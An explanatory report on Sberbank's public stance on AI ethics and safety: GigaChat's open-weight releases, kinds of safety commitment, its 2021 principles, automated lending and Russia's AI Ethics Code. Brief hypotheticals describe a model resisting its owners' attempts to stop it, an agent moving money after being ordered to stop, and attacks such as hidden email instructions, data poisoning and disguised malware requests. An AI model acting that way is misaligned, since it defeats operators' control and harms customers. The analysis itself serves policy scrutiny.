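# Sber's public stance on AI ethics, safety and catastrophic risk

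## Sber, GigaChat and the promises AI developers make about safety

Sberbank, which has used the short name Sber since 2020, is Russia's largest bank and is state-controlled. Its main AI product is GigaChat, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. In March 2021 the bank adopted five principles of AI ethics, and it has since made public statements about the uses and dangers of AI. What these statements commit Sber to depends on who owns the bank, what it builds and what kind of promise it has made.

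### The bank and its models

Russia's Ministry of Finance bought the controlling stake in Sber from the central bank with money from the National Wealth Fund, a state reserve. The ministry received 50% of the capital and 52.32% of the voting shares, and the central bank kept one voting share, according to Nikolova's *Sberbank's controlling stake gets sold to Russian Ministry of Finance*. Finance Minister Anton Siluanov chairs Sber's supervisory board. Sber earned 1.706 trillion roubles in 2025, and its shareholders voted to pay out half of that, of which 425 billion roubles goes to the state budget, according to Lenta.ru's *Акционеры Сбера утвердили рекордные дивиденды* (2026). The government that would write any Russian law on AI therefore controls, and draws income from, one of the companies the law would bind.

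Herman Gref has run the bank since November 2007. He became an ally of Vladimir Putin in the 1990s, while working in the St Petersburg city administration, and was minister of economic development and trade from 2000 to 2007. bne IntelliNews places him in the "liberal" camp of Russian economic policy, and he once urged full privatisation of Sberbank. He later set out to turn it into a digital "ecosystem" with services well beyond banking, but the invasion of Ukraine set the plan back. Shareholders re-elected him in 2023 for another four years. The United States and the European Union have imposed sanctions on Gref and the bank.

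GigaChat began as a mostly closed product. *GigaChat Family* (GigaChat team, 2025) describes a set of models that the team trained from scratch with Russian as the priority. The team kept its stronger models, Lite, Pro and MAX, on its own servers, where users could reach them only through a website, a Telegram bot or a programming interface. It published three fairly small models with 20 billion parameters each (parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour). These three have open weights, which means that anyone can run or alter them outside the developer's control. Their MIT licence allows commercial use, re-hosting and further training without restriction.

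In July 2026 Sber gave away its flagship too, releasing the 432-billion-parameter GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the model as free both to users of the GigaChat assistant and to developers. GigaChat 4 replaced it on 26 November 2026, again under the MIT licence. A press release, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (ITWeb, 2026), presents the new model as able to work independently in the background for several hours and more than a hundred steps. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the model draws up a plan, uses outside software, checks the result and corrects its mistakes. *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4* (Сергеева, 2026) notes that a smaller version, GigaChat 4 37B, needs only one or two graphics cards, so a company can run it on its own premises.

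Sber compared GigaChat 4 with models from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM in China and from Mistral in France. GigaChat 4 came first in Russian conversation (86 points against 82 for Qwen 3.5) and tied for first in general tasks. The comparison did not include the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the usual examples of frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable in the world. Whether Sber is a frontier developer matters here because frontier developers have made the most demanding safety promises.

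### What a developer can promise

Promises about AI safety range from statements of good intentions to laws enforced by fines. They can be roughly ranked, mainly by how much an outsider could check. Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes good code. The skill that lets the model repair a hospital's software may also let it write malware, such as a program that locks the hospital's files until somebody pays. This example and the figures that follow are invented.

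AI ethics principles are at the bottom. They are general statements of how an organisation says it will build and use AI, usually without tests or penalties. The company might declare that its AI does no harm and that people remain in control, which requires nothing in particular of the coding model. An outsider can check that the statement exists, when the company published it and whether anyone has since reworded it. If criminals use the model to attack a hospital, critics will call that a breach, the company can answer that the criminals did the harm, and the principle is too vague to settle the dispute.

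An industry code is a single text that many companies sign. Signatories might promise to assess a model's risks before release and to name a person responsible for it. For a coding model, someone at the company should therefore have assessed the malware risk in writing. Outsiders can look up the signatories, ask who the responsible person is, and check whether the code's administrators have ever expelled a member, but they usually cannot see the risk assessment. Russia's 2021 AI Ethics Code is a voluntary code of this sort, and Russian companies are still producing new ones. At the conference where Sber launched GigaChat 4, a council on generative software development presented a manifesto on work with AI agents. The manifesto's first signatories included the minister of digital development and Kirill Menshov, a senior vice-president of Sberbank who chairs the council. Its central idea is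 that agents do the work while a person sets the goal, grants permissions, accepts the results and can stop the agent. Companies that join must follow four principles, one of them on verification and security. The press release mentions no penalty for companies that sign and then ignore the principles.

Numbers normally first appear in the model card, a document published with a model that describes it, its test results and its limits. Developers often call a long card centred on safety a system card. Our company's card could report that the model, or a filter around it, refused 470 of 500 requests for malicious code. It could also include results from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the faults. The testers might, for example, have disguised their requests as homework for a security course and got working malware in 12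 of 60 tries. If the company publishes its test questions, outsiders can repeat the test and compare results. Open weights make this much easier, since testers need no permission and the company cannot change the model halfway through. The weakness is that nobody obliges a company to run an unflattering test or publish the result. The card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, for example, has long tables of scores in mathematics, coding and Russian, but no section on safety.

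A refusal rate also doesn't measure what the model is able to do. A model that refuses 94% of requests for malware may still be able to write it, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. To measure the ability itself, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give real help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act beyond human control. To get the most out of the model, evaluators remove its refusals, give it the tools a hacker would have, and have it attack a mock company network, where it must complete a dozen steps to get from the first weak password to the customer database. Or they recruit two groups of novices, give one group the model and the other only a search engine, and count how many in each group produce a working attack. An outsider can judge the method if the company describes it, and can try to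 repeat it if the weights are open. But a detailed account of a successful attack is useful to attackers, so companies have a decent reason to withhold some of it, and readers can't tell whether that is the real reason.

Suppose the evaluation shows that the model breaks into the mock network, unaided, in three attempts out of ten. A developer with a frontier safety framework decides beforehand whether that is too many, by publishing rules that name dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one triggers. Our company might have written that if the model succeeds in more than two attempts out of ten, it will not release the weights and will monitor customer accounts for signs of misuse. It must now do both or publicly break its own rule. Outsiders can compare the result with the threshold, and can notice if the company moved the threshold shortly before the result came in. But the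 company still chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

Thresholds of this kind matter more for open weights than for a model that stays on the developer's servers. A developer who runs the model can add a content filter, a separate check that blocks certain requests and answers, and can close the accounts of people who abuse the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, and the developer can't recall it after thousands of people have copied it. The developer therefore has to prevent misuse mostly through the decision whether to release the weights.

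With an outside audit, the company no longer judges its own model. Auditors would receive the coding model without its filters, repeat the break-in test, read the raw records of earlier tests and perhaps interview the staff who ran them. The public needs to know who the auditors were, who paid them, what they could see, and whether they could publish an unwelcome conclusion without the company's permission, because an audit the company can block is little more reliable than the company's own claims.

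Law ranks highest because it binds even companies that would never sign a voluntary commitment. A legislature could require the malware test before release, make the company report serious incidents within days, and let a regulator fine it or stop sales. Anyone can read the law and follow its enforcement in the courts. But laws are not always strict. A statute that requires labels on AI-generated pictures does nothing about malware, and a company that follows a good voluntary framework may do far more than its government demands. When the state owns the developer, as it does with Sber, it also matters whether the regulator has ever ruled against a state company.

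The ladder ranks promises by what others can verify, so a developer's conduct may be better or worse than its rank. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing gets no credit for the testing, because outsiders can't tell it apart from a company that tests nothing.

### Three meanings of *bezopasnost*

Russian uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both "safety" and "security". In discussions of AI it covers at least three concerns, and a translator has to guess from context which one a speaker means.

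The kind of safety most familiar to a bank is protecting its systems from attack. Stanislav Kuznetsov, a deputy chairman of Sber's board, was talking about this kind in 2022 when he warned customers that fraudsters were distributing fake Sberbank apps to take over their phones. AI gives attackers new targets. They can hide instructions in an email that a bank's AI assistant will read, slip corrupted examples into a model's training data, or steal the model. In the invented case, the company would be asking how to keep other people's malware off its own servers.

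*Bezopasnost* can also mean control of what a model says. Developers use training, refusals and content filters to try to prevent replies that break the law, insult the customer, give reckless medical advice or embarrass the company. For example, the GigaChat team's 2025 paper says that the people who prepared the training dialogues scored the safety of each individual response, along with its factual accuracy, how well it followed instructions and other criteria. What counts as unsafe varies by country, depending on the law and on which subjects a company would rather avoid. For the coding model, this kind of safety means refusing requests for malware.

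The gravest concern is catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through its own behaviour. Misuse could mean malware that shuts down a country's power stations in winter. A model could also cause a catastrophe through its own behaviour if it worked unattended for long periods, pursued something its owners did not intend and resisted their attempts to stop it. Debate about these outcomes often focuses on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, because it could carry out most of the steps to a disaster without human help. Dangerous-capability evaluations and frontier safety frameworks exist largely because of this concern.

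A company can succeed at one kind of safety and fail at others. A bank can defend its own network well and still publish the weights of a model that writes malware for anyone who downloads it. A model can refuse every question about politics but guide a polite, technically fluent user through an attack on a water utility. These kinds of safety do overlap, since a company that fails to protect its servers may have a dangerous model stolen. Still, an executive who says the company takes *bezopasnost* (which means both "safety" and "security") seriously may be telling the truth about network security without having considered worse dangers.

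For Sber, the questions are which of these promises it has made in a form that outsiders could check, and which kind of safety it had in mind.

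## 2021: Sber's five principles of AI ethics

At the start of March 2021, Sberbank's Executive Board, which Gref chairs, approved five principles of AI ethics for the whole group. Banks.am's *Sber becomes one of Russia's first business groups to set AI ethics* (2021) reported the decision on 2 March. According to Kommersant (2021), only three Russian companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, had similar principles before the national AI Ethics Code appeared that October. Sber said that it had drawn on the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which the president had approved, and that it already used AI in most of its processes, products and services.

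In autumn 2020 Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sber's Executive Board, told an online World Economic Forum summit that AI algorithms must be controllable and manageable, interpretable and traceable, stable and reliable, honest, and unbiased. Four of these five requirements reappeared almost unchanged in the March 2021 principles, with "responsible" replacing "honest". Mondo Visione's *Sberbank Takes Part In WEF's 4th Summit* (2020) also lists the risks he named, beginning with "losing control and hurting people and society". Another was the manipulation of public opinion, including fake news. The 2021 principles do not address it, although Sber later released models that write prose and generate realistic pictures.

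### The wording

Two full English versions of the principles exist, in PLUSworld's *Sber developed AI ethics principles* (2021) and East-West Digital News' *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles*. They agree on the substance, but some differences in wording affect how much Sber promised.

Under the heading "Secure AI", Sber says that its development and use of AI are safe, manageable and controllable "to the fullest extent possible", or "as much as possible" in the East-West Digital News version. A breach would be hard to prove, because a critic would have to show that Sber left out a precaution it could have taken, such as a switch that stops a faulty model, and Sber is best placed to judge what was possible.

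In the next sentence, Sber states without any such qualifier that it takes account of the risks and "does not allow" AI systems to get out of control or harm people. Taken literally, this rules out even one injury to a customer, and perhaps even one case of an algorithm wrongly refusing a creditworthy family a mortgage. Sber defines neither "control" nor "harm", so it could dispute that the refusal counts as harm. It would be harder to dispute that an AI agent was out of control if it kept moving money after an operator ordered it to stop, even if nobody lost any.

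PLUSworld has "safe" and "safety" in this passage where East-West Digital News has "secure" and "security", because the Russian *bezopasnost* can mean either. The reference to harming people suggests that Sber meant more than defending its network, though how much more is uncertain. Vedyakhin's 2020 remark is Sber's earliest known wording on loss of control, and the March 2021 sentence is the earliest that the Executive Board adopted. Neither explains how a system might escape control. GigaChat was still two years away, and a bank's most likely worry at the time was a faulty model doing damage at scale, for example by blocking thousands of legitimate payments before anyone noticed. The words are broad enough to cover an AI that resists its owners, but Sber set no test or threshold for that danger and named no one with the authority to shut a system down.

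Sber later published the weights of its flagship models, which allows others to remove the models' refusals. This is in some tension with the promise, but whether it amounts to letting a system out of control depends on whether the promise covers systems Sber doesn't run itself. Sber could reasonably answer that it doesn't, because the sentence before it concerns AI "at Sber".

Sber concludes the Secure AI principle by saying that adopting AI is never an end in itself and that clients, employees and society must trust the technology. A survey could test whether the trust requirement is met, if Sber said what level of trust is too low.

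Under "Explainable AI", Sber accepts responsibility for the AI it uses and "strives to ensure maximum transparency", internal control and predictability. This commits Sber only to trying. Despite the heading, the text doesn't promise to explain anything to anyone. Transparency could mean that a refused borrower learns the reason, that an inspector can examine the model, or only that Sber's own engineers can follow what it did. The firmest commitment is that Sber never uses AI to illegally process citizens' personal information or its corporate clients' information. A court or regulator could establish a breach of that commitment, but the law already forbids such processing.

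Under "Reliable AI", Sber ensures that its systems work stably and maintains the equipment they need. A long failure of an AI service would breach this principle, though Sber sets no figure for acceptable downtime or error. The principle also contains Sber's strongest commitment on rights, which is to give the highest level of guarantees of all human rights and freedoms when it uses AI and to support only lawful uses. The guarantee is unqualified but has no means of enforcement, because Sber does not say what people should do if an AI system violates their rights.

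The commitments under "Responsible AI" are the loosest. Sber promises to always focus on the needs of clients and employees when it introduces AI, to use AI to improve customers' experience, and to deal responsibly with "all concerns". Ignoring a serious complaint would be a breach, but Sber did not specify where it receives concerns about AI or how long it has to reply, and the person who complained would need to know both to prove the breach.

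"Fair AI" means that Sber applies the technology fairly, objectively and on equal terms. In PLUSworld's version, Sber also "is committed" to making AI benefit human development, while in the other it only "strives" to do so. Fairness is the one idea in the list that statisticians can readily measure, for example by checking whether the bank approves men and women with the same repayment prospects at the same rate. But there are several measures, and a lender often can't satisfy all of them at once. If one group defaults more often, a lender using an accurate model will refuse more of that group, including more of those who would have repaid. Sber chose no measure and named no groups to compare, so it could answer almost any finding of bias with a different definition of fairness.

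Gref said that Sber had not yet found answers to a number of ethical problems, even after studying the best practice abroad, and that it would improve the principles as answers emerged. He invited experts' opinions and stressed that Sber was not imposing the principles on anyone outside the group. A few months earlier, Vedyakhin had gone further and called for common international principles, with monitoring to see that everyone complied.

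### The working group and its record

Sber set up an AI ethics working group inside its ESG committee, which coordinates the bank's environmental, social and governance work. According to PLUSworld, the group deals with disputed ethical questions, helps shape employees' AI ethics, is responsible for implementing the principles, examines the risks of particular uses of AI, and monitors how well the principles work and how society sees them.

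The group reviews the risks of a use of AI "at the request of the internal customer", meaning a unit of the bank, and assesses the consequences together with the group's Risk Committee. Units have no stated duty to request a review, and Sber does not mention any power to delay or veto a system. The group also carries out the principles and monitors the results, so it assesses its own work.

Sber named no members when it announced the working group. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code* lists Andrey Neznamov, managing director of Sberbank's AI Regulation Center, as a member of the commission that looks after the national code. A list of contributors from AI Alliance Russia (2025) places Neznamov, Fokina and Cheremnykh at the bank's Human-Centered AI Center. These listings don't establish that any of them belonged to the 2021 working group.

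Sberbank's *Code of Corporate Ethics and Business Conduct*, in an edition issued after the national AI code, later repeated the five headings and made the principles mandatory for all employees. Employees who break the corporate code may face disciplinary measures, and the bank considers compliance in performance reviews and promotions. Under these rules, a manager who knowingly launched a discriminatory scoring model could, in theory, lose a promotion.

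But the code gives employees little help in recognising such a case. It includes worked examples on gifts, side jobs, insider trading and customers who want to avoid money-laundering checks, but none on AI. There are hotlines for corruption, fraud, cybersecurity and bad treatment by a superior, but not for AI. An employee worried about a model could still use the general rule on reporting infringements of customers' rights, or go to the corporate ombudsman, who reports to Gref.

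The *Sber Impact Report for 2021* covers the year in which the bank adopted its AI principles. It has chapters on climate, human rights, business ethics and cybersecurity, but none on AI ethics. Its list of policies that promote responsible relations with customers includes the personal-data policy and rules on charity and procurement, but not the AI principles. Sber states in the report that all employees receive regular training in sustainability, including ethics, compliance and cybersecurity.

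Sberbank's *Annual Report* for 2023 has a short box on AI ethics, in which the bank says the subject matters for security, fairness and privacy and that it has a "Code of AI Ethics". On the surrounding pages, Sber reports that more than 67,000 employees completed training on the corporate code that year, that the compliance hotline received 2,432 queries, and that the bank confirmed 57 violations with signs of corruption, dismissed 23 employees and disciplined 21 others. Sber can therefore report on an ethics code in detail, but for AI it published no number of systems reviewed, complaints received or projects changed.

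Sber doesn't mention the working group in the same report's description of how it manages its ESG work. The ESG committee, the group's parent, met 11 times in 2023, and Sber lists its topics as goals, policy documents, the ESG report, new products and large projects. Sber also sets out who is responsible for each of nine subjects, including climate, cybersecurity, human rights and business ethics, but not AI ethics. The group may have met often and done useful work without anyone writing it up, but the only public record of it in these documents is a list of duties from March 2021.

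### Decisions without people

The principles are tested most by the bank's lending decisions. In February 2026 Gref told the Public Administration Congress that AI makes 99.9% of decisions concerning individuals and an average of 75% of those concerning companies, with the exception of two products, according to Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026). He added that the bank was replacing the word "automated" with "autonomized" and was "moving toward eliminating people from all processes". He said he saw no banking function that would be beyond AI in five years' time.

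Gref wrote in the 2023 annual report that AI made 100% of retail lending decisions. Vedyakhin repeated the claim in March 2024 and predicted that AI would decide 70% of corporate loans by year-end, according to Interfax's *Sberbank plans to generate earnings of around 450 bln rubles in 2024* (2024). Gref expected 60% by year-end, according to Reuters' *Russia's Sberbank*. Some of these percentages refer to loans, while the latest refers to decisions of every kind, and Gref did not define a decision.

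Sber had 108.5 million retail clients at the end of 2023. If it made one decision a year about each of them, and AI made 99.9% of those decisions, AI would make about 108.4 million and people about 108,500. If the AI were wrong in one case in a hundred, it would make more than a million mistakes a year, about ten times the number of cases that people decided.

Nobody can check every decision such a system makes, but people can still control it. A lender can have a model estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and approve everyone whose estimate falls below a cut-off of, say, 5%. Staff never see the applications, but they choose the cut-off, track how many approved loans go bad, test samples of decisions and go back to the previous model if the new one works badly. In some ways this is better control than a bank has over thousands of loan officers with their own habits, because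 the bank can record and replay every decision and correct the rule for everyone at once. The danger is that an error in the rule also affects everyone at once. This kind of control is compatible with "controllable as much as possible", provided that somebody monitors the system, but Gref did not say who does.

Explaining the decisions is harder. A traditional scorecard adds and subtracts points for income, past arrears and so on, so a bank can tell a refused applicant which items lowered the score most. Sber said in its 2023 report that it had developed credit-risk models for retail loans on the latest neural-network architecture. A neural network combines its inputs in many layers of calculation, and no single step corresponds to a reason. Engineers can estimate which inputs mattered by changing one at a time and observing the result, but the estimate may mislead when inputs depend on each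 other. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Bank of Russia cited explaining the logic of AI credit scoring to customers as a useful practice, but Sber did not promise to do this in 2021.

Neither the principles nor the corporate code gives customers the right to have a person reconsider an AI decision, and Interfax's account of Gref's remarks doesn't mention such a right. Sber does handle ordinary complaints, some of which may lead an employee to review a refusal. The Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) presents a higher standard in an advisory ethics code for financial institutions, under which clients should be told when they are dealing with AI and be able to decline. This recommendation may concern chatbots more than credit decisions. If it does cover credit, Gref's figure implies that at most one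 decision in a thousand went to a person at the customer's request, so either very few customers want a human decision or few know they could request one.

In making the case for automation, Gref said that losses on lending were 60% lower than with manual processes, that costs had fallen, and that a company now waited five to seven minutes on average for a decision. Speed helps a small firm that needs to pay a supplier, and borrowers also benefit when a bank stops making loans they can't repay. One could add that a model doesn't take bribes, which matters at a bank that confirmed 57 violations with signs of corruption in a single year.

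The 60% figure is difficult to assess without knowing what Sber compared. If AI handles routine loans and people handle the difficult ones, the loans people decide on will show higher losses however well they judge. The economy matters too. Sber's cost of credit risk on loans held at amortised cost fell from 1.54% of the portfolio in 2022 to 0.74% in 2023, a 52% drop that the bank attributed to better loan quality. A comparison between an older, manual period and a newer, automated one could therefore show a large improvement even if AI contributed little. A fair test would randomly assign similar applications to people and to the model over the same months.

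A bank's losses also reflect only the people it lent to who defaulted, not the people it refused who would have repaid, so it could cut its losses by turning more people away. Sber's retail loan portfolio grew by 29.3% in 2023, when AI made all its retail lending decisions, which is evidence against this. But the total could grow even if the model treated particular groups unfairly, and the principles on fairness and harm should protect those groups. Sber could test for this by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and publishing how many repaid.

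## 2021 to 2026: Russia's AI Ethics Code and Sber's part in it

Sber's principles of March 2021 applied only to its own group. By the end of October, the bank had helped write a national code of AI ethics and become one of its first signatories.

### Drafting and signing

In December 2020 Putin called for a moral and ethical code for AI and said that professionals and business should help to shape it, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The AI Alliance, whose founders include Sber, wrote the text in 2021 with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. The Presidential Administration supported the work. In September the drafters discussed the text with developers, businesses and officials at a round table in the upper house of parliament, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation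 Council* (2021). Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that about 500 experts had taken part in the drafting, HSE University reported. More than 1,000 discussed the Code, according to AI Alliance Russia's guide to it.

The signing took place in Moscow on 26 October 2021, at a forum on AI ethics that the Analytical Center organised. Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration, attended. The Alliance's six members signed, along with universities, research institutes and state companies such as Rosatom and Rostelecom.

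Sber helped write the code as well as signing it. At the signing ceremony, Vedyakhin spoke of a code "to which Sberbank had considerably contributed", according to the AI Alliance's announcement. He did not say which clauses the bank had worked on. In its account of the drafting, Kommersant singled out Sberbank among the Alliance's members as the corporation "responsible" for developing AI in Russia.

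The people involved were open about their commercial reasons. Vedyakhin argued that AI has some independence in its decisions, that people often can't see how it reaches them, and that rules would build the trust the industry needs to grow. Tatiana Matveeva, who heads the president's office for information technology, expected the Code to help Russian developers win acceptance abroad. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for AI development, said the Code would keep developers from repeating known mistakes and let companies tell the public "we are good". Vedyakhin also told the forum that large corporations had already lost customers and share value over AI ethics, and that the bank's AI ethics committee, presumably the working group from March, was one of its most difficult.

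### What signatories agree to

The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* has two parts, one with principles and rules of conduct and one on how to apply them. It covers "AI actors", including developers, data suppliers, operators, customers and the officials who write rules for AI. It applies only to civil uses of AI, and only to matters that Russian law does not yet regulate. Joining is voluntary, and those who join agree to follow "recommendations". The code only encourages the steps that an outsider could check most easily, such as assessing a system's risks or telling users that they are talking to a machine.

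Clause 1.1 of the code makes a "human-centered and humanistic approach" the central criterion for judging anyone's conduct, and gives the highest value to the individual's rights and freedoms. But it also includes preserving traditions and the foundations of nations, peoples and social groups, and the drafters did not say which should prevail in a conflict. If a teenager asked a chatbot how to leave a strict religious family, a developer could cite the clause to defend either a frank answer or an evasive one. Russia has since set up an advisory council on AI ethics that includes representatives of its traditional religions.

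Clause 1.4, on discrimination, has a large gap. Signatories should check that their algorithms and data do not *intentionally* discriminate, and the Russian original has the same qualifier. Krainov told the forum that discrimination usually comes from patterns in the training data that the developer can't see. A model might, for example, infer a person's nationality from a name or telephone number that nobody meant to include. The Alliance's own guide opens its list of ethical problems with a recruiting tool that favoured men because of patterns in historical data, and that tool would pass a check for intentional discrimination. The drafters encourage signatories to use methods that detect discrimination by race, sex, age, income and other traits, but add that rules for treating groups of users differently don't count as discrimination if the company openly declares them. A lender that published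 a higher interest rate for one age group could rely on this exemption.

Under the risk-based approach in clause 2.1, signatories should pay attention to ethics in proportion to the danger, so a film recommender needs less scrutiny than a program that reads X-rays. They should consider both how likely a threat is and how large it could be, in the short and the long term, including risks that are merely possible. In principle this gives an unlikely catastrophe some weight. The weak point is that signatories assess their own systems under clause 1.5. Outside assessment is welcome only for critical applications "in special cases", and only if it harms neither the system's performance and security nor the developer's trade secrets. This is much weaker than the description given by Ruslan Ibragimov, a lawyer at HSE University who helped draft the Code, who said that it prescribes the need for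 an independent assessment of risks.

Under clause 2.5, signatories should tell users that they are dealing with AI when this affects their rights or critical areas of their lives, and should let them end the conversation. In answers published on the AI Alliance Russia website, the commission that administers the Code has since called disclosure desirable but opposed a universal requirement, because disclosure may be unjustified in some situations and superfluous in others. The second reason is sound, since users of a chess program, for example, don't need a notice. The first is harder to assess without examples. The Alliance's guide mentions a university course that an AI helped to teach for six months without any student noticing, and it is not clear whether the commission would object to this.

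On data security, signatories must obey Russia's personal data law, which already applies to them, and should develop new defences against unauthorised access. They should also use "high-quality and representative datasets" from reliable sources. Representative data is difficult for a bank to assemble because its repayment records leave out the applicants it refused.

The third principle is that humans are always responsible for what AI does. RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that Chernyshenko was still citing it in September 2026, when he told a youth festival that a person must remain responsible for decisions based on AI's recommendations. His wording implies that AI recommends and a person decides, but by Gref's account AI itself makes almost all of Sber's decisions about individuals. Sber can still comply with clause 3.2,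 which allows the responsible "person" to be a legal entity such as Sberbank. Clause 3.1 is more awkward for Sber because it says signatories should provide human supervision, including a way for a person to cancel legally or socially significant decisions, "where reasonably applicable". Sber could argue that people can't reasonably review millions of credit decisions, but a refused borrower could reply that a person can reasonably review an individual refusal.

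The strictest provision is clause 2.4, which prohibits any application of an AI system capable of purposefully harming people, property or the environment, at any stage from design to operation. Taken literally, this would forbid red teaming a model that can write malware, although testers have to run the model to find out what it can do. The drafters probably meant systems built to do harm, but the clause is not limited to them. Because it covers useful tests as well as attacks, it gives developers little guidance on either.

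The remaining principles deal with how developers treat each other and the public. The fifth puts the development of AI above the interests of competition. This differs in emphasis from the original version of the national AI strategy, which included support for competition among its seven principles, according to the Moscow law professor Yulia Kharitonova. Clause 5.3 encourages developers to warn each other about critical vulnerabilities, which is valuable when several companies build on the same open models. Clause 6.1 encourages them to give users credible information about a system's harms and limitations. Sber's model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra falls short of this clause because it has no section on safety.

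### The clause on "strong" AI

Clause 2.9, headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems), is the part of the Code that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design and each version is better at making the next improvement, so its abilities could grow faster than people can check them. Neither of the clause's two sentences mentions self-improvement. In one, the drafters encourage signatories to collaborate on identifying ways of creating universal ("strong") AI and on preventing the threats it may carry. In the other, they say that the use of strong AI "should be under the control of the state".

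The English translation is a little misleading. In the Russian original, signatories are to cooperate in finding and verifying *information* about ways of creating strong AI, which sounds more like monitoring what others are building than joint research. The Russian also puts "the question of the use" of strong AI under state control. A government could claim to control that question by adopting a policy, without inspecting any systems.

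The larger problem is that the clause covers the use of strong AI but not its creation. If such a system escaped from a company's servers during testing, before anyone had put it to use, state control might not yet apply. Clause 2.4 treats testing as a kind of use, but it uses a different Russian word (*ispolzovanie*, against *primenenie* in clause 2.9), so it is unclear whether clause 2.9 covers testing too. The Code also does not define strong AI, provide a test for recognising it, require developers to notify anyone or name the authority in charge.

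State control may also not be a safeguard in itself. A government might want a powerful system for its own purposes, and because the Code excludes military AI, clause 2.9 would not apply if the state used strong AI in weapons. The Ministry of Finance already holds a majority of Sber's votes, so a strong version of GigaChat would be under some state control from the first day, regardless of how safely Sber had built it.

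The vagueness of clause 2.9 partly reflects disagreement among participants at the signing forum. Their estimates of when strong AI would arrive ran from seven years to several decades, Kommersant reported. Kirill Kaem of the Skolkovo Foundation, a state-backed innovation centre, thought it would take at least 15 years. Some participants wanted to prepare at once and to organise control over its *development*, which the clause lacks. Others wanted to concentrate on nearer problems such as unintended discrimination. The drafters still deserve some credit for naming recursive self-improvement in an industry code in October 2021, well before GigaChat existed. Sber's own principles from March 2021 do not mention it, although their promise that AI will not get out of control is firmer than anything in the clause.

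### From signature to commission

An organisation applies to join through the Commission for the Implementation of the Code, which considers the application and enters the organisation's name in a public register. The new signatory should appoint an AI ethics officer, if possible on joining or within two months. The officer is responsible for carrying out the Code inside the organisation and answers outsiders' questions about it. Officers can set up internal ethics commissions for disputed cases, and their organisations may nominate them for the national commission, according to the Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025).

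The Code's only incentive is that joining and following it "may be taken into account" when an organisation receives support measures, which for many Russian technology companies would mean help from the state. It contains no penalty, no procedure for expelling a member and no deadline for a risk assessment.

The commission's 2024 white paper, by Neznamov, Krainov and colleagues, lists Neznamov, of Sberbank's Human-Centered AI Center, as the commission's chair and his colleague Fokina as its executive secretary. Sberbank has only one of the commission's 23 places, alongside people from Yandex, the mobile operators MTS and Beeline, universities and the government's Analytical Center. But its employees hold the two posts most involved in setting the agenda, and the AI Alliance runs the secretariat. Three of the white paper's four editors also worked at the bank. This doesn't show that Neznamov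 favours Sber, but a complaint about Sber would go to a body chaired by a Sber manager, and the Code has no rule on when a member should stand aside.

Seven working groups do the detailed work. Four deal with medicine, education, justice and journalism. A fifth, led by Anna Abramova of MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, and Daria Chirva of ITMO University, develops a method for assessing risks. A sixth, led by Krainov, collects good practices and decides which to include in a common set. The drafters wanted this set to hold "best and/or worst practices" and be open to the public, so that developers could learn from each other's failures. They did not specify whether an entry about a failure would name the company.

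The seventh group is the one that could give the Code some force, because it draws up criteria for compliance and assesses whether signatories meet them. Andrey Kuleshov, an analyst at a centre for international IT cooperation, leads the group, and Neznamov is one of its six members. If the group assessed Sberbank, Neznamov would help judge his own employer.

Anyone can also report an unethical use of AI through a form on the Code's website. The commission promises to review the message and reply, but has set no time limit for its reply. If a borrower reported a suspicion that Sber's model had refused them a loan because of their nationality, the commission could explain the Code and perhaps ask Sber's ethics officer for an account, but it could not order the bank to reconsider. The commission publishes the most important questions with its answers, in general terms. The two it features concern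 disclosure and the reliability of search engines that use generative AI, and neither names a company.

The commission has published no ruling against a signatory and announced no removal. The website lists about fifty news items going back to the public discussions of 2021, and roughly half report new signatures. The rest include recommendations on self-driving cars, digital simulations of people and the transparency of algorithms, a memorandum with Iran, and two ceremonies for AI ethics awards. The Code's administrators may settle complaints in private or receive few of them, but it is unlikely that hundreds of organisations have gone more than four years without a breach.

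### What the number of signatories measures

Officials and Sber executives usually describe the Code's progress by counting signatures. In October 2021 Chernyshenko hoped that up to a hundred more companies would join by the end of the year. About 30 organisations had joined by November, and the total reached 113 a year later, according to the AI Alliance's *New organizations have joined the Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*. Vedyakhin announced more than 200 at an economic forum in September 2023 (AI Alliance, *Alexander Vedyakhin*, 2023). By the summer of 2024 the total was just over 400.

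The number of signatories doubled to 820 on 18 September 2024, when 423 organisations joined the Code. The AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that two trade associations, Russoft and the Association of Laboratories for the Development of AI, brought in their members under the new status of "associated signatory". An associated signatory declares its adherence to the Code but takes no part in the system of ethics officers or in the commission's work. Ten organisations signed separately that day, which suggests that about 410, roughly half of the 820, joined through the associations on these terms. As summarised in DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024), the announcement by the government's National Center for AI Development gave the full total without distinguishing the two kinds of signatory.

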